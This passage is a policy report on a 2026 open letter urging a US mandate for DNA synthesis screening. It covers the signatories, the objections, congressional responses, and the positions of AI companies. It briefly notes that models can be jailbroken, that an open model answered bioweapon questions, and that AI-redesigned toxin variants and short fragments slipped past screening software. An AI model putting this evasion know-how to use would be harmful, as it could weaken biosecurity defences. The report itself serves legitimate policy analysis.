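Only Altman and Amodei ran an entire company. Hassabis and Suleyman headed AI units inside Google and Microsoft, and the chief executives of Google, Microsoft and Meta did not sign. All the signatures are from individuals, not companies. A chief executive's signature is still good evidence of the company's position, but the signature of a researcher such as Barak, who also holds a university post, is weaker evidence.

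Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies had the most signatories among DNA providers. Four Twist executives signed, including chief executive Emily Leproust and head of policy and biosecurity James Diggans, who also chaired the board of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Gammack signed for Ansa, along with two of its co-founders. The chief technology officer of ATUM and the chief executives of Ribbon Bio and Azenta Life Sciences also signed.

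ARI says about four companies control a significant portion of bulk DNA synthesis: Integrated DNA Technologies, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher. Of these, only Twist's leaders signed the letter, which makes the industry's support look less complete. One applications scientist from Integrated DNA Technologies signed, and no one from GenScript or Thermo Fisher did. Not signing doesn't show opposition, but FAI's description of the signatories as leaders from "the American companies that actually manufacture synthetic DNA" suggests broader participation by manufacturers than the list shows. Kevin Flyangolts, chief executive of Aclid, has a different commercial interest, because Aclid sells screening services and a mandate would bring it customers.

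Sceptics of the AI industry's claims also signed. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of exaggerated claims for AI. Tristan Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harms from technology companies. Ben Brooks, an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called the signatories "unusual bedfellows" in the center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). The sceptics' signatures support the claim that the case for screening does not depend on a particular view of AI, which the AI executives' signatures alone could not have done.

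The list also includes the Nobel laureate David Baker, who designs proteins, and several former security officials. Among them are Gerald Parker, a former head of biosecurity at the White House National Security Council, and Wormuth, the NTI president and former Army secretary. Wormuth wants screening to be one of several layers of defence, along with measures such as managed access, which limits who can use the riskiest tools. Screening would not catch someone who can get a pathogen from a laboratory where they work, because that person has no need to order DNA. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the 2001 anthrax letters to someone with that kind of access, a former employee of the Army's own biodefense laboratory.

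### Objections to a mandate

Opponents say that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that compliance could burden smaller companies, according to Quartz, which cites *The Wall Street Journal* for both points.

The first of these dates back to at least 2006, when the federal advisory board found that scientists disagreed on how to define the sequences associated with dangerous agents and how best to screen for them, and warned that this would make regulation difficult. Customer checks have the same problem. Gammack concedes that deciding who has a legitimate reason to buy can depend on subjective judgment, and wants objective standards that an auditor can check.

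But providers already make these judgments, each in its own way. When ARI interviewed synthesis companies and scientists who buy from them, nearly all said the biggest burden of screening was uncertainty about what counts as good enough. Companies did not know whether they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists could not predict which orders a provider would flag or what paperwork would clear them. Under a federal standard, providers would still face hard cases, but they would all settle them the same way. ARI supports a mandate and chose whom to interview, so the finding is only suggestive.

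A clear definition can still go out of date as AI design tools improve. Mehta and Hopkins accept that a mandate could become a compliance exercise with little security value if there are no validated ways to measure what screening tools catch. But they say that NIST has been developing such measurements for several years with encouraging results, and that standards based on what a tool can detect stay useful longer than a fixed list. This is a good reason to base the mandate on performance tests.

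The industry's history partly supports the opponents' argument about cost. Human review of flagged orders was already expensive in 2009, and falling DNA prices left providers less margin to pay for it. That year GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed replacing human analysis with an automated check against a preselected list. The check was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and after criticism its backers withdrew the proposal within months. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* likewise says that companies that screen find it harder to compete on price as DNA gets cheaper and labour gets more expensive, and warns that a mandate could make this worse.

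A mandate would impose the cost of screening on every competitor in the market it covers. That would address Gammack's complaint about losing orders to companies that don't screen, but not the complaint of small firms that would have to start screening. ARI cites a British analysis that put the security benefit of mandatory screening at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. If the analysis's assumptions about pandemic risk hold, that ratio supports a mandate as public policy, but small providers would still have to pay for a benefit that goes to the public.

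These costs also underlie the worry about regulatory capture. Mehta and Hopkins propose expanding the market for outside screening services so that small providers don't have to build their own systems. ARI argues that manufacturing economies of scale, rather than screening, already keep newcomers out of the bulk market, while smaller firms compete in specialized products where screening is a small part of costs. Start-ups often already know their customers from working closely with them, and ARI suggests that regulators could accept light documentation of this.

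Ansa's support is some evidence for ARI's view, since Ansa is not among the four large bulk suppliers. But Ansa already screens, so a mandate would cost it little. Firms that don't screen have the most to lose, and they had no reason to sign. The danger to small companies therefore looks manageable but real.

*Practical Questions* also raises the possibility that a national law would lead customers to switch to cheaper foreign providers that need not screen. The remedy is to regulate sales to US customers wherever the seller is, as S. 3741 would. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide and that US rules could plausibly reach about half of global orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to keep American customers. ARI found only one Chinese company that had attested to following the US framework, which suggests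 that many others would have to do more to comply.

A federal working group that began in 2007 preferred voluntary guidance because it could change with the science more easily than a law, and noted that guidance would need no new regulatory apparatus. But the government took 13 years to revise its 2010 guidance, so this flexibility did little to keep it current. A law can also leave the technical details to regulations, as S. 3741 would.

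### How Congress and the White House responded

The organizers hoped the letter would help pass S. 3741. Josh Wentzel, a senior fellow at FAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the measure was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial", and Brooks hoped the letter would "spur progress on the Hill".

The clearest official response came from Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, who quoted the letter when he wrote to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, on 24 June 2026. Ossoff pointed out that more than 400 days had passed since President Trump ordered a new screening framework within 90 days (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). He asked whether the framework existed yet, whether the government was considering tighter rules on DNA synthesis, and what further authority the science office needed from Congress. He requested written answers by 17 July and sent copies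 to the secretaries of commerce and health, among others. The signatories had appealed for a new law, but Ossoff asked mainly about the late executive policy and did not endorse a bill or call for a mandate.

The White House does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter, although its November 2026 policy tightened screening for federally funded buyers.

The letter's influence on the House is hard to establish. H.R. 3029, which passed in July, was introduced more than a year before the letter, and the timing of H.R. 10197 doesn't show that the letter prompted it. By early December 2026, neither chamber had passed a screening mandate.

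## OpenAI's statements on screening

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the June 2026 letter, which supports a screening mandate more plainly than the company's own papers did. OpenAI's two submissions to the White House in 2025 never mention synthesis screening, and the biodefence plan it launched the day after the letter covers the subject in half a sentence. In September 2026, the company endorsed a California bill that requires providers to screen. It does not appear to have endorsed any of the federal bills that would do the same.

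OpenAI describes screening as one of society's biological defences "outside of AI models" and says governments and companies should strengthen these defences together. Its own work focuses mainly on the models. It trains them to withhold detailed laboratory instructions, blocks suspicious requests and suspends users who misuse them.

### Testimony and submissions, 2023 to 2025

Altman raised biological risk in Congress two months before the first bill on mandatory screening. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Jon Ossoff, who later quoted the joint letter to the White House, pressed him to name the AI capabilities that concerned him. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Altman reluctantly offered two examples, a model that could manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and one that "could help create novel biological agents", which he called "a great threshold". He did not say how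 anyone would get the materials.

OpenAI had a better occasion to raise screening in March 2025, when the White House science office was gathering proposals for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI's 15-page submission (Lehane, 2025) covers state AI laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI, but contains nothing on synthesis screening or the sale of DNA. Biology comes up only within the abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), in a request that the government give AI companies "tools and classified threat intelligence" to reduce risks that frontier models make worse.

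OSTP was also responsible for the 2024 screening framework, whose funding condition was due to take effect six weeks later, so OpenAI was writing to the people who would decide the future of federal screening policy. Screening was evidently not among the many things OpenAI wanted from the White House that spring, but its silence isn't evidence of opposition, since OSTP had asked about AI.

Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, three days after Trump ordered a replacement for the framework. Fortune's account of the testimony is mostly about infrastructure and competition with authoritarian states (Fortune, 2025). Altman told the senators, "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it."

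The company's first clear statement on screening came the next month. In OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a post of 18 June, the company announced that it expected its coming models to reach the "High" level in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the internal rules by which it handles dangerous capabilities. A High model could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training who wanted to create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then listed ways to strengthen defences beyond its own products:

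> This could include strengthened nucleic acid synthesis screening

OpenAI mentions screening favourably but only in passing, in a list whose other items are earlier detection of new pathogens, hardened infrastructure and investment in biosecurity. "Could include" makes screening a suggestion, and "strengthened" does not specify whether a law should require it. OpenAI added that the work would build on "the recent Executive Order", presumably Trump's order of May 2025. That order dealt mainly with federally funded research but arguably looked beyond it, so a reader could take the sentence as support for a mandate or for tighter grant conditions.

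The same post contains OpenAI's most direct statement that access to materials limits the danger from its models. "Physical access to labs and sensitive materials remains a barrier," the company wrote, but it added that such barriers "are not absolute". It also warned that other developers might not take the same precautions, and that widely accessible AI skills in biology might soon coincide with "increasingly available life-sciences synthesis tools".

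Together these passages make a good case for a mandate. OpenAI can control only its own models' answers, while a check on DNA orders works the same way whichever model the buyer consulted. If synthesis is also becoming easier to obtain, the physical barrier will weaken unless someone maintains it. OpenAI set out these premises in June 2025 but did not conclude that Congress should require providers to screen.

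OpenAI did not treat the physical barrier as a reason to relax its own safeguards. It promised not to release a High model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. It also conceded that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways", presumably including one about how easily an attacker could buy the right DNA.

Four months later, on 27 October 2025, Lehane (2025) sent Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, OpenAI's proposals for regulatory reform, which again left out screening. Most of the 11 pages concern electricity, including a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. The only request related to biological weapons is for relief from export controls. US law can treat sharing controlled technical knowledge with a foreign colleague as an export, and OpenAI wanted general permission for vetted staff to test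 models in CBRN subjects without waiting for a licence.

That request would help a company find out how dangerous its models are, but it would do nothing about the supply of DNA. By then Kratsios's office was almost three months late with the replacement screening framework, and OpenAI did not mention it. OpenAI also used the paper, which was about cutting regulation, to ask for wider tax credits and a strategic reserve of copper and rare earths, so the paper's focus does not fully explain the omission.

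### Three days in June 2026

OpenAI published two policy papers within a day of the joint letter, one before it and one after. Neither asks for a screening mandate.

The first, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), proposes a federal law on frontier models. It specifies legal duties for AI developers, such as annual outside audits, incident reports and, eventually, a government evaluation before the most capable models are released. On biology, OpenAI asks policymakers to invest in "AI-enabled biodefense" and to have agencies study safety systems for emerging biological risks. The paper does not mention synthesis screening or DNA providers.

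The letter asking Congress for a law appeared late on 3 June, signed by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. On 4 June the company published *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a nine-page action plan that does not explain the request. Its only reference to screening is in a sentence on the importance of building a broader biodefence ecosystem, "such as improving synthesis screening and supply chain resilience".

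None of the plan's five actions involves DNA synthesis screening. They cover access to OpenAI's biology models for trusted institutions, medical countermeasures, early warning, diagnostics and response, and measuring results. The word "screening" appears once more, in a list of tasks where AI could help during an outbreak, but there it probably means testing people for infection. OpenAI's list of what governments can do includes paying for test facilities, speeding up procurement and supporting manufacturing, but not regulating the sale of DNA. A footnote uses the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research from Trump's May 2025 order but does not mention that order's instructions on screening. OpenAI's short post introducing the plan does not mention screening.

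The sentence before the phrase on screening begins "Biology is physical". OpenAI was explaining that AI alone cannot deliver a vaccine, because useful progress also depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and public trust. The same dependence would slow an attacker, but OpenAI doesn't make that argument in the plan. Although the wording resembles the argument about a material chokepoint, it would be a mistake to cite the passage as a claim that scarce materials keep OpenAI's models safe.

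The mismatch may have an innocent explanation. Think tanks organized the letter, and OpenAI's staff may have finished both papers before Altman and Kwon signed it. Still, the papers show that in early June the company's written programme did not include the two executives' support for a mandate.

### The California endorsement

OpenAI made its firmest commitment on 9 September 2026, when Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company was "formally endorsing" four California bills, including AB 1864, Assemblymember Marc Berman's screening bill. Lehane, by then chief global affairs officer, wrote that AB 1864 would require gene synthesis providers and makers of benchtop synthesizers to follow federal screening standards, "strengthening an important physical safeguard against AI-enabled biological ...".

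AB 1864 mandates screening in California. Under the enacted text, reproduced in the legislative tracker GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), a provider may not make synthetic DNA or RNA in the state, or sell or deliver it to a customer there, unless it follows the federal framework as revised in September 2024 and posts a public statement that it does. The same rule applies to makers of benchtop synthesizers. Everything a provider "should" do under the framework is a legal requirement in California, including its provisions on customer checks, reporting and record-keeping.

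The law applies regardless of how the buyer is funded. A provider would have to screen an order from a privately funded start-up in San Diego, even if the provider were in another state. The law also covers most of what the June letter asked for and follows the letter's suggestion that states build on existing federal guidelines.

The law also has weaknesses. It relies on self-attestation, which the White House has since abandoned, and does not provide for audits or test orders. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each day a violation continues, so a provider that ignored the law for 150 days could owe up to $750,000, the cap in S. 3741, if the attorney general could prove how long the violation lasted. Providers do not have to screen fragments as short as 50 nucleotides until October 2027.

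Lehane's phrase "federal screening standards" also quickly became outdated. AB 1864 adopts only the September 2024 version of the framework, and later federal revisions do not apply unless the legislature amends the law. Under California's usual timetable, as described by GovBuddy, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Providers will then have to follow a framework that the White House replaced in November 2026. The bill's sponsors had described a power for the state health department to adopt newer federal guidelines, but the enacted text does not include it.

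OpenAI endorsed AB 1864 after both chambers had passed it, the Assembly by 77 votes to none on the final version. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 23 June 2026, lists Anthropic but not OpenAI among the supporters, and lists no opposition. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four bills in the past and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". Lehane's post does not identify those bills.

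OpenAI took little political risk by endorsing AB 1864 after the legislature had passed it, and it would not bear the cost of compliance because it doesn't sell DNA. But the endorsement was a real change of position, and it came while Governor Gavin Newsom could still veto the bill. In October 2025, OpenAI had warned OSTP against a patchwork of state rules on national security. Newsom had made a similar argument in 2021 when he vetoed an earlier screening bill, AB 70. He doubted that a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best approach to an international problem, and the bill's funding plan was unworkable. Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September.

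### The three data bills in Congress

On 15 September, six days after the California announcement, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company also supported three federal bills. NDTV's *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats* (2026) identifies them as the Scale Biology Act, the Web of Biological Data Act and the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act. The headline could easily lead readers to think that OpenAI had endorsed a federal screening mandate.

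OpenAI believes the bills will help prevent AI models from accelerating the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026). ABC Color's *OpenAI respalda proyectos de ley en EEUU sobre IA* (2026) adds that the bills address the biosecurity risks of AI and the defensive technology AI could help create.

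The Web of Biological Data Act would direct the Secretary of Energy to create a single point of entry where researchers could access high-quality biological data, especially data that the federal government manages or pays for, according to *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), a summary by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). Congress set up the commission to study biotechnology and national security. The summary mentions no duty to screen DNA orders.

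In Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026), Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who introduced the Senate version, calls AI-ready data the foundation of future American biotechnology and says the bill would keep the Chinese Communist Party from exploiting US data. He did not present the bill mainly as a defence against bioweapons. NSCEB's *Congress takes steps to make biological data a strategic national resource* groups the bill with others based on the commission's recommendations about biological data.

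Reuters and NDTV name the other two bills OpenAI endorsed, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Scale Biology Act, but do not describe their provisions. The first title suggests standards for data that AI systems can use, while the second gives little indication of the bill's contents. Either bill could include a screening clause, but neither outlet reports one, and OpenAI did not mention screening among its reasons for the endorsement.

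Better data could still help with defence, for instance by letting researchers train models that recognize an unfamiliar pathogen or design a vaccine against it, but this is very different from stopping a dangerous order. The same data could also make biological models more capable in general, which would benefit OpenAI commercially, since it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. The endorsements fit the company's strategy of equipping defenders with AI, but in them OpenAI takes no position on whether providers should have to screen.

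### No endorsement of a federal mandate bill

OpenAI does not mention S. 3741 or H.R. 10197 in its June 2026 papers or in Lehane's September post, and Reuters does not list them among the bills the company backed on 15 September. Besides the three data bills, the spokesperson mentioned only a provision of the FRONTIER Act that would require leading AI companies to hire independent safety evaluators. OpenAI also does not mention the Securing Gene Synthesis Act in its 2025 submissions, all of which it wrote after that bill had lapsed.

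When the sponsors of S. 3741 announced it in February 2026, Senator Tom Cotton's office, in *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), listed Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies, Aclid, Ginkgo Bioworks, NSCEB and a research consortium as supporters. The list included no AI developer. Integrated DNA Technologies thus backed a specific federal mandate months before the June letter, which its top executives did not sign. NSCEB supports both the screening bill and the Web of Biological Data Act, so OpenAI could have endorsed the two together without departing from the commission's programme.

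H.R. 10197 was two weeks old when OpenAI announced its federal endorsements, which may explain why OpenAI left it out. S. 3741, however, had been public for more than seven months. OpenAI might object to how S. 3741 is drafted, or prefer to wait for a merged bill, but it gives neither reason in these papers. In his September post, Lehane promised support for serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed", which makes a drafting objection harder to rely on.

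OpenAI has taken a firmer position on state legislation than on federal legislation. It has endorsed a binding California law by name. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has signed a request for Congress to make screening mandatory nationwide, but the company has not publicly endorsed S. 3741.

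## Anthropic's statements on screening

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly supported a screening mandate in January 2026, more than four months before he signed the joint letter. In earlier testimony and submissions, the company warned repeatedly about AI and biological weapons but did not ask for any action on DNA orders. By late June 2026, Anthropic also supported California's screening bill, AB 1864, but it does not appear to have endorsed a federal bill.

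### Testimony to the Senate in 2023

Amodei testified about biological risk to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI models could help with the hardest steps in making a biological weapon, which require knowledge not available on Google or in textbooks. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) reported that models could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that within two or three years models would fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards.

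Amodei told the senators that private action was not enough and recommended three kinds of policy, none of which would have affected the sale of DNA. He wanted the United States to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to trained models, to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and to fund research on how to measure what models can do.

The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a bill to require screening, had been introduced a week before the hearing. Amodei mentioned neither the bill nor screening in his written testimony or his answers to questions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record, lists no written answers to follow-up questions. Amy Klobuchar, who introduced S. 3741 with Tom Cotton in 2026, was at the hearing but asked Amodei about AI-assisted scams.

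When Senator Josh Hawley asked about the supply chain, Amodei replied that chips, chipmaking equipment and stored models had "substantially more bottlenecks" than the software side of AI. The same reasoning supports checks on DNA providers as a material chokepoint. In 2023 Amodei wanted to keep dangerous models from attackers, but he did not discuss restricting their access to dangerous DNA.

### The March 2025 submission

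Anthropic gave a more specific warning on 6 March 2025, in its response to the White House science office's request for ideas on an AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) wrote that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development". The company had found this in its own tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the US and UK governments' AI institutes. It also reported that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, answered most questions about biological weaponization even when the user's malicious intent was clear. Anthropic did not consider R1 capable enough to be a direct threat.

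The R1 result is a good argument for safeguards outside the models. Someone who runs a downloaded model is beyond the reach of Anthropic's filters and most rules Congress could impose on American AI companies, but that person still has to get the DNA. Anthropic instead concluded that the government needed to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. It asked the White House to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's office for testing models, and to build a team with expertise in both AI and national security. It also wanted NIST to develop tests for national security risks and write security standards for AI computing clusters. Anthropic did not mention the role in screening that President Biden's 2023 order had given NIST.

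The submission's most detailed proposals on physical supply concern chips. Anthropic asked for controls on the H20, a chip made for sale to China, and for agreements with other governments to prevent smuggling. It also requested more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, because these controls "are only effective with proper enforcement".

One of these requests concerned a January 2025 rule that let buyers in many countries order nearly 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold because smugglers could exploit the existing one. Buyers can evade DNA screening in much the same way, by ordering pieces too short to trigger a check. Anthropic's policy staff had therefore worked out how to regulate individual orders of a physical good, but they applied that thinking only to computing hardware.

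The White House had asked about AI, which partly explains the omission, as it does for OpenAI's submission that month. But Anthropic's ten pages covered many subjects, including 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and extra questions about AI in the Census Bureau's survey of how Americans spend their time. The science office also ran the federal screening framework. The omission suggests that screening was a low priority for Anthropic, since the company named biological weapons as a leading danger and still didn't raise the subject, but it doesn't show that Anthropic opposed screening.

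Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, also didn't mention screening in written answers he gave a House committee on 10 September 2025. Representative Haley Stevens had asked how urgent the threat from models like R1 was and how Congress could get foreign models evaluated. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) recommended tighter chip controls and a stronger testing office at NIST. The questions were about AI and China, so DNA screening wasn't an obvious subject.

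Clark's evidence nonetheless supports screening. Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization to an updated version of R1, which refused four. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, so each responded to about half. A response doesn't necessarily help an attacker, but these results are a reason not to rely on refusals alone.

### Amodei's essay of January 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay (Kahn, 2026) published on 26 January 2026, Amodei wrote, "I am supportive of mandated gene synthesis screening." The word "mandated" makes this much firmer than OpenAI's passing mention of screening in June 2025. Amodei named no bill, possibly because S. 3741 was not introduced until three days later.

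Amodei raised screening in reply to some sceptics' objection that society can block biological weapons by means unrelated to AI, the most prominent example being checks on DNA orders. He answered that no federal rule required providers to screen, and cited Kevin Esvelt's influenza test orders. He wrote loosely of an order "containing the sequence of the 1918 flu", when the team had ordered fragments. The November 2026 policy has since added a requirement, but only for federally funded buyers.

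He added that screening would be only one tool and "a complement to guardrails on AI systems, not a substitute". He supported a mandate but argued that it wouldn't relieve AI companies of their own duties. He did not return to screening when he discussed defences against biological attack, which he said included safeguards on models, government action, and biodefence such as early detection, cleaner air and faster vaccines. The government action would begin with transparency rules for AI developers, followed by narrower laws as the risks became clearer.

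Amodei is less confident than OpenAI that access to materials is still a barrier. He thinks advances in molecular biology have already lowered the barriers to making a biological weapon, "especially in terms of availability of materials", and that the main obstacle left is the expertise required. He fears AI will remove that obstacle by guiding an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months, as technical support helps someone fix a computer. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

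Amodei's essay therefore doesn't support the claim that scarce materials limit the danger from AI. His account strengthens the case for a mandate, although he doesn't spell out the argument that follows from it. If materials are easy to get and AI supplies the expertise, little stands in an attacker's way except the safeguards on the models, and Amodei concedes that "all models can be jailbroken", meaning that users can trick them into ignoring their rules. Mandatory screening would make materials harder to get again.

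Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons, and on some models they account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of serving users. Amodei worries that competitors could save money by removing theirs, and he argues that no company can solve this problem alone. Jason Gammack of Ansa Biotechnologies makes the same complaint about DNA providers that skip screening. If competition makes voluntary safeguards too fragile for AI companies, it probably does the same for DNA companies.

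### The bills Anthropic has supported

Anthropic has endorsed one screening mandate by name, California's AB 1864. The state Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2026 analysis lists the company among the bill's supporters. Anthropic's support carried more political weight than OpenAI's endorsement in September because it came while a committee could still amend or stop the bill.

Anthropic does not appear to have similarly endorsed a federal bill. Amodei's testimony did not mention the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which lapsed two months before the company's March 2025 submission. Cotton's office did not include Anthropic in its February 2026 list of S. 3741's supporters. The June letter does not mention a specific bill, and the company does not appear to have endorsed S. 3741 or H.R. 10197 since.

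The company has been more active on federal rules for AI models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed legislation modeled on aircraft regulation. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons, and the government could block models that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. None of the measures he lists deals with DNA sales.

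Anthropic later turned the proposal into a draft bill and took it to Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A biological weapon is one of three permitted grounds for blocking a model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented proposals the company had advocated since June.

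Anthropic had less reason to draft a screening bill because S. 3741 already existed. But the existing bill also made an endorsement easy, especially since Anthropic's representatives were already meeting lawmakers. The two proposals would fit together administratively, because Anthropic's draft would have independent evaluators of AI models register with the Commerce Department, and S. 3741 would put the same department in charge of screening.

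### Why model testing came first

Anthropic has explained several times why it prioritized testing models. At the 2023 hearing, Amodei warned that without a way to measure the risks, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". He called testing a "scaffolding" for addressing many concerns, since a test for one danger could lead to tests for others. In March 2025, Anthropic said that developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks, but that the government first needed the capacity to produce and weigh that evidence. Clark added that the company had less national security expertise than the government.

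In June 2026, Amodei wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks from AI would take, so an early law could easily have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported measures that would provide information or keep options open, such as export controls on chips and transparency laws like California's SB 53. Amodei conceded that these measures were not enough but said they had "felt like all that was possible".

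This is a reasonable explanation for putting tests and transparency ahead of stricter rules on models. It doesn't explain Anthropic's silence on DNA screening, because the danger that providers might sell parts of a virus to the wrong person was well understood long before Claude existed. A likelier explanation is that Anthropic spoke about the technology it makes, mostly to officials who had asked about AI, though the company hasn't said so.

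Anthropic has not explained why it began to support a mandate. Growing concern about its own models may be a reason, but the dates fit only loosely. By mid-2025 the company had evidence that models might substantially help an attacker, yet Clark's answers that September still didn't mention screening. The record shows that Anthropic moved from silence to public support, with no sign that it ever opposed a mandate. The record doesn't show that screening has replaced model testing as the company's priority, since the federal bill Anthropic drafted in 2026 is about AI models.

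In June, Amodei signed a letter asking Congress to regulate DNA providers. In his essay from the same month, he also writes that in fields AI is likely to accelerate, including biomedicine, he worries more about regulation slowing progress than about it failing to address important risks. His main example is the approval of new drugs, although a broad reading of the passage could suggest reluctance to put new rules on biotechnology companies.

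## Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and the companies that did not sign

OpenAI and Anthropic have each endorsed only one screening mandate by name, California's. At Google, Microsoft and Meta, support for a mandate comes from five executives who signed the June 2026 letter: Demis Hassabis and Pushmeet Kohli of Google, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Alexandr Wang of Meta. None of the three companies is known to have asked for such a law in its own name. Microsoft has led a study of whether screening software can recognize toxins that AI has redesigned. Nobody from xAI, Amazon or Nvidia signed the letter, but that doesn't mean those companies oppose a mandate.

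### Google and Google DeepMind

Hassabis signed as chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. FAI also lists him as a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which he shared with another signatory, the protein designer David Baker. Kohli holds posts at both Google DeepMind and Google Cloud.

Two people this senior are unlikely to have appealed to Congress under their job titles against the company's wishes, so their signatures are fair evidence that Google doesn't object to a mandate, but much weaker evidence that it would work to get one passed.

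Google submitted its policy recommendations for the AI Action Plan in March 2025. According to NITRD, the federal computing research office that helped run the consultation, the government sought ways to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. The government published 10,068 responses. In a summary of its response, Google put investment in AI first, beginning with reforms to meet the industry's growing demand for energy.

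Just Security, a law and policy site that compared the submissions, reports that Google wanted the government to work with private laboratories and intelligence agencies on security threats from AI, including chemical and biological ones. The site's account of Google's security proposals does not mention DNA orders. This is only weak evidence that Google did not raise screening, because a summary can leave out a passing reference.

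Some of Google's other requests concern AI models and are not objections to a screening mandate. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, but this would not affect state laws on DNA providers, such as California's AB 1864. It also opposed mandatory disclosures that could expose trade secrets or help attackers get around a model's safeguards. A screening mandate would not require Google to disclose anything about its models.

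Google also argued that a developer cannot be responsible for every later use of its model, and that whoever deploys the model should be liable for misuse. This doesn't amount to support for mandatory screening, because a company can hold that view of liability without wanting new rules for DNA providers. A mandate would fit the view fairly well, though, since it places a duty on the company that handles the dangerous material.

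### Microsoft's signatories

Suleyman heads only Microsoft's AI division, which press coverage can obscure. For example, the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article refers to "AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft".

Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer and had worked on DNA screening for more than two years before he signed, so his signature reflects expert judgment as well as seniority. But a chief scientific officer doesn't usually decide which laws a company supports.

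Just Security does not name Microsoft or Meta among the respondents it compares, so its roundup does not show whether either company raised screening in March 2025. Horvitz's research is a better guide to what Microsoft has said about screening.

### Microsoft's test of screening software

AI protein design tools can generate a new sequence for a protein that is designed to preserve its shape, which largely determines what it does. In 2023 Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, set out to learn whether toxins redesigned this way would escape detection.

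They began with a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity that Horvitz was organizing with Baker and others. Using freely available tools, they generated thousands of variants of ricin, a plant toxin, on a computer. Horvitz then asked two DNA providers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen the variants. In a Microsoft Research podcast, he recalls that thousands got through at both companies. *The Paraphrase Project*, the home page for the research, dates the report on this first trial to 27 October 2023.

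The main study was much broader. The team generated 76,080 sequences based on 72 proteins of concern, mostly toxins and a few viral proteins, and sent them to four developers of screening software, according to *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The team used another program to predict how each protein would fold, as a rough guide to which variants might work. They did not make any of the proteins.

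The software flagged nearly all 72 proteins in their natural form but missed many of the redesigned versions. *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool caught only about 23 percent of them. After most vendors upgraded their software, the average detection rate rose to 72 percent.

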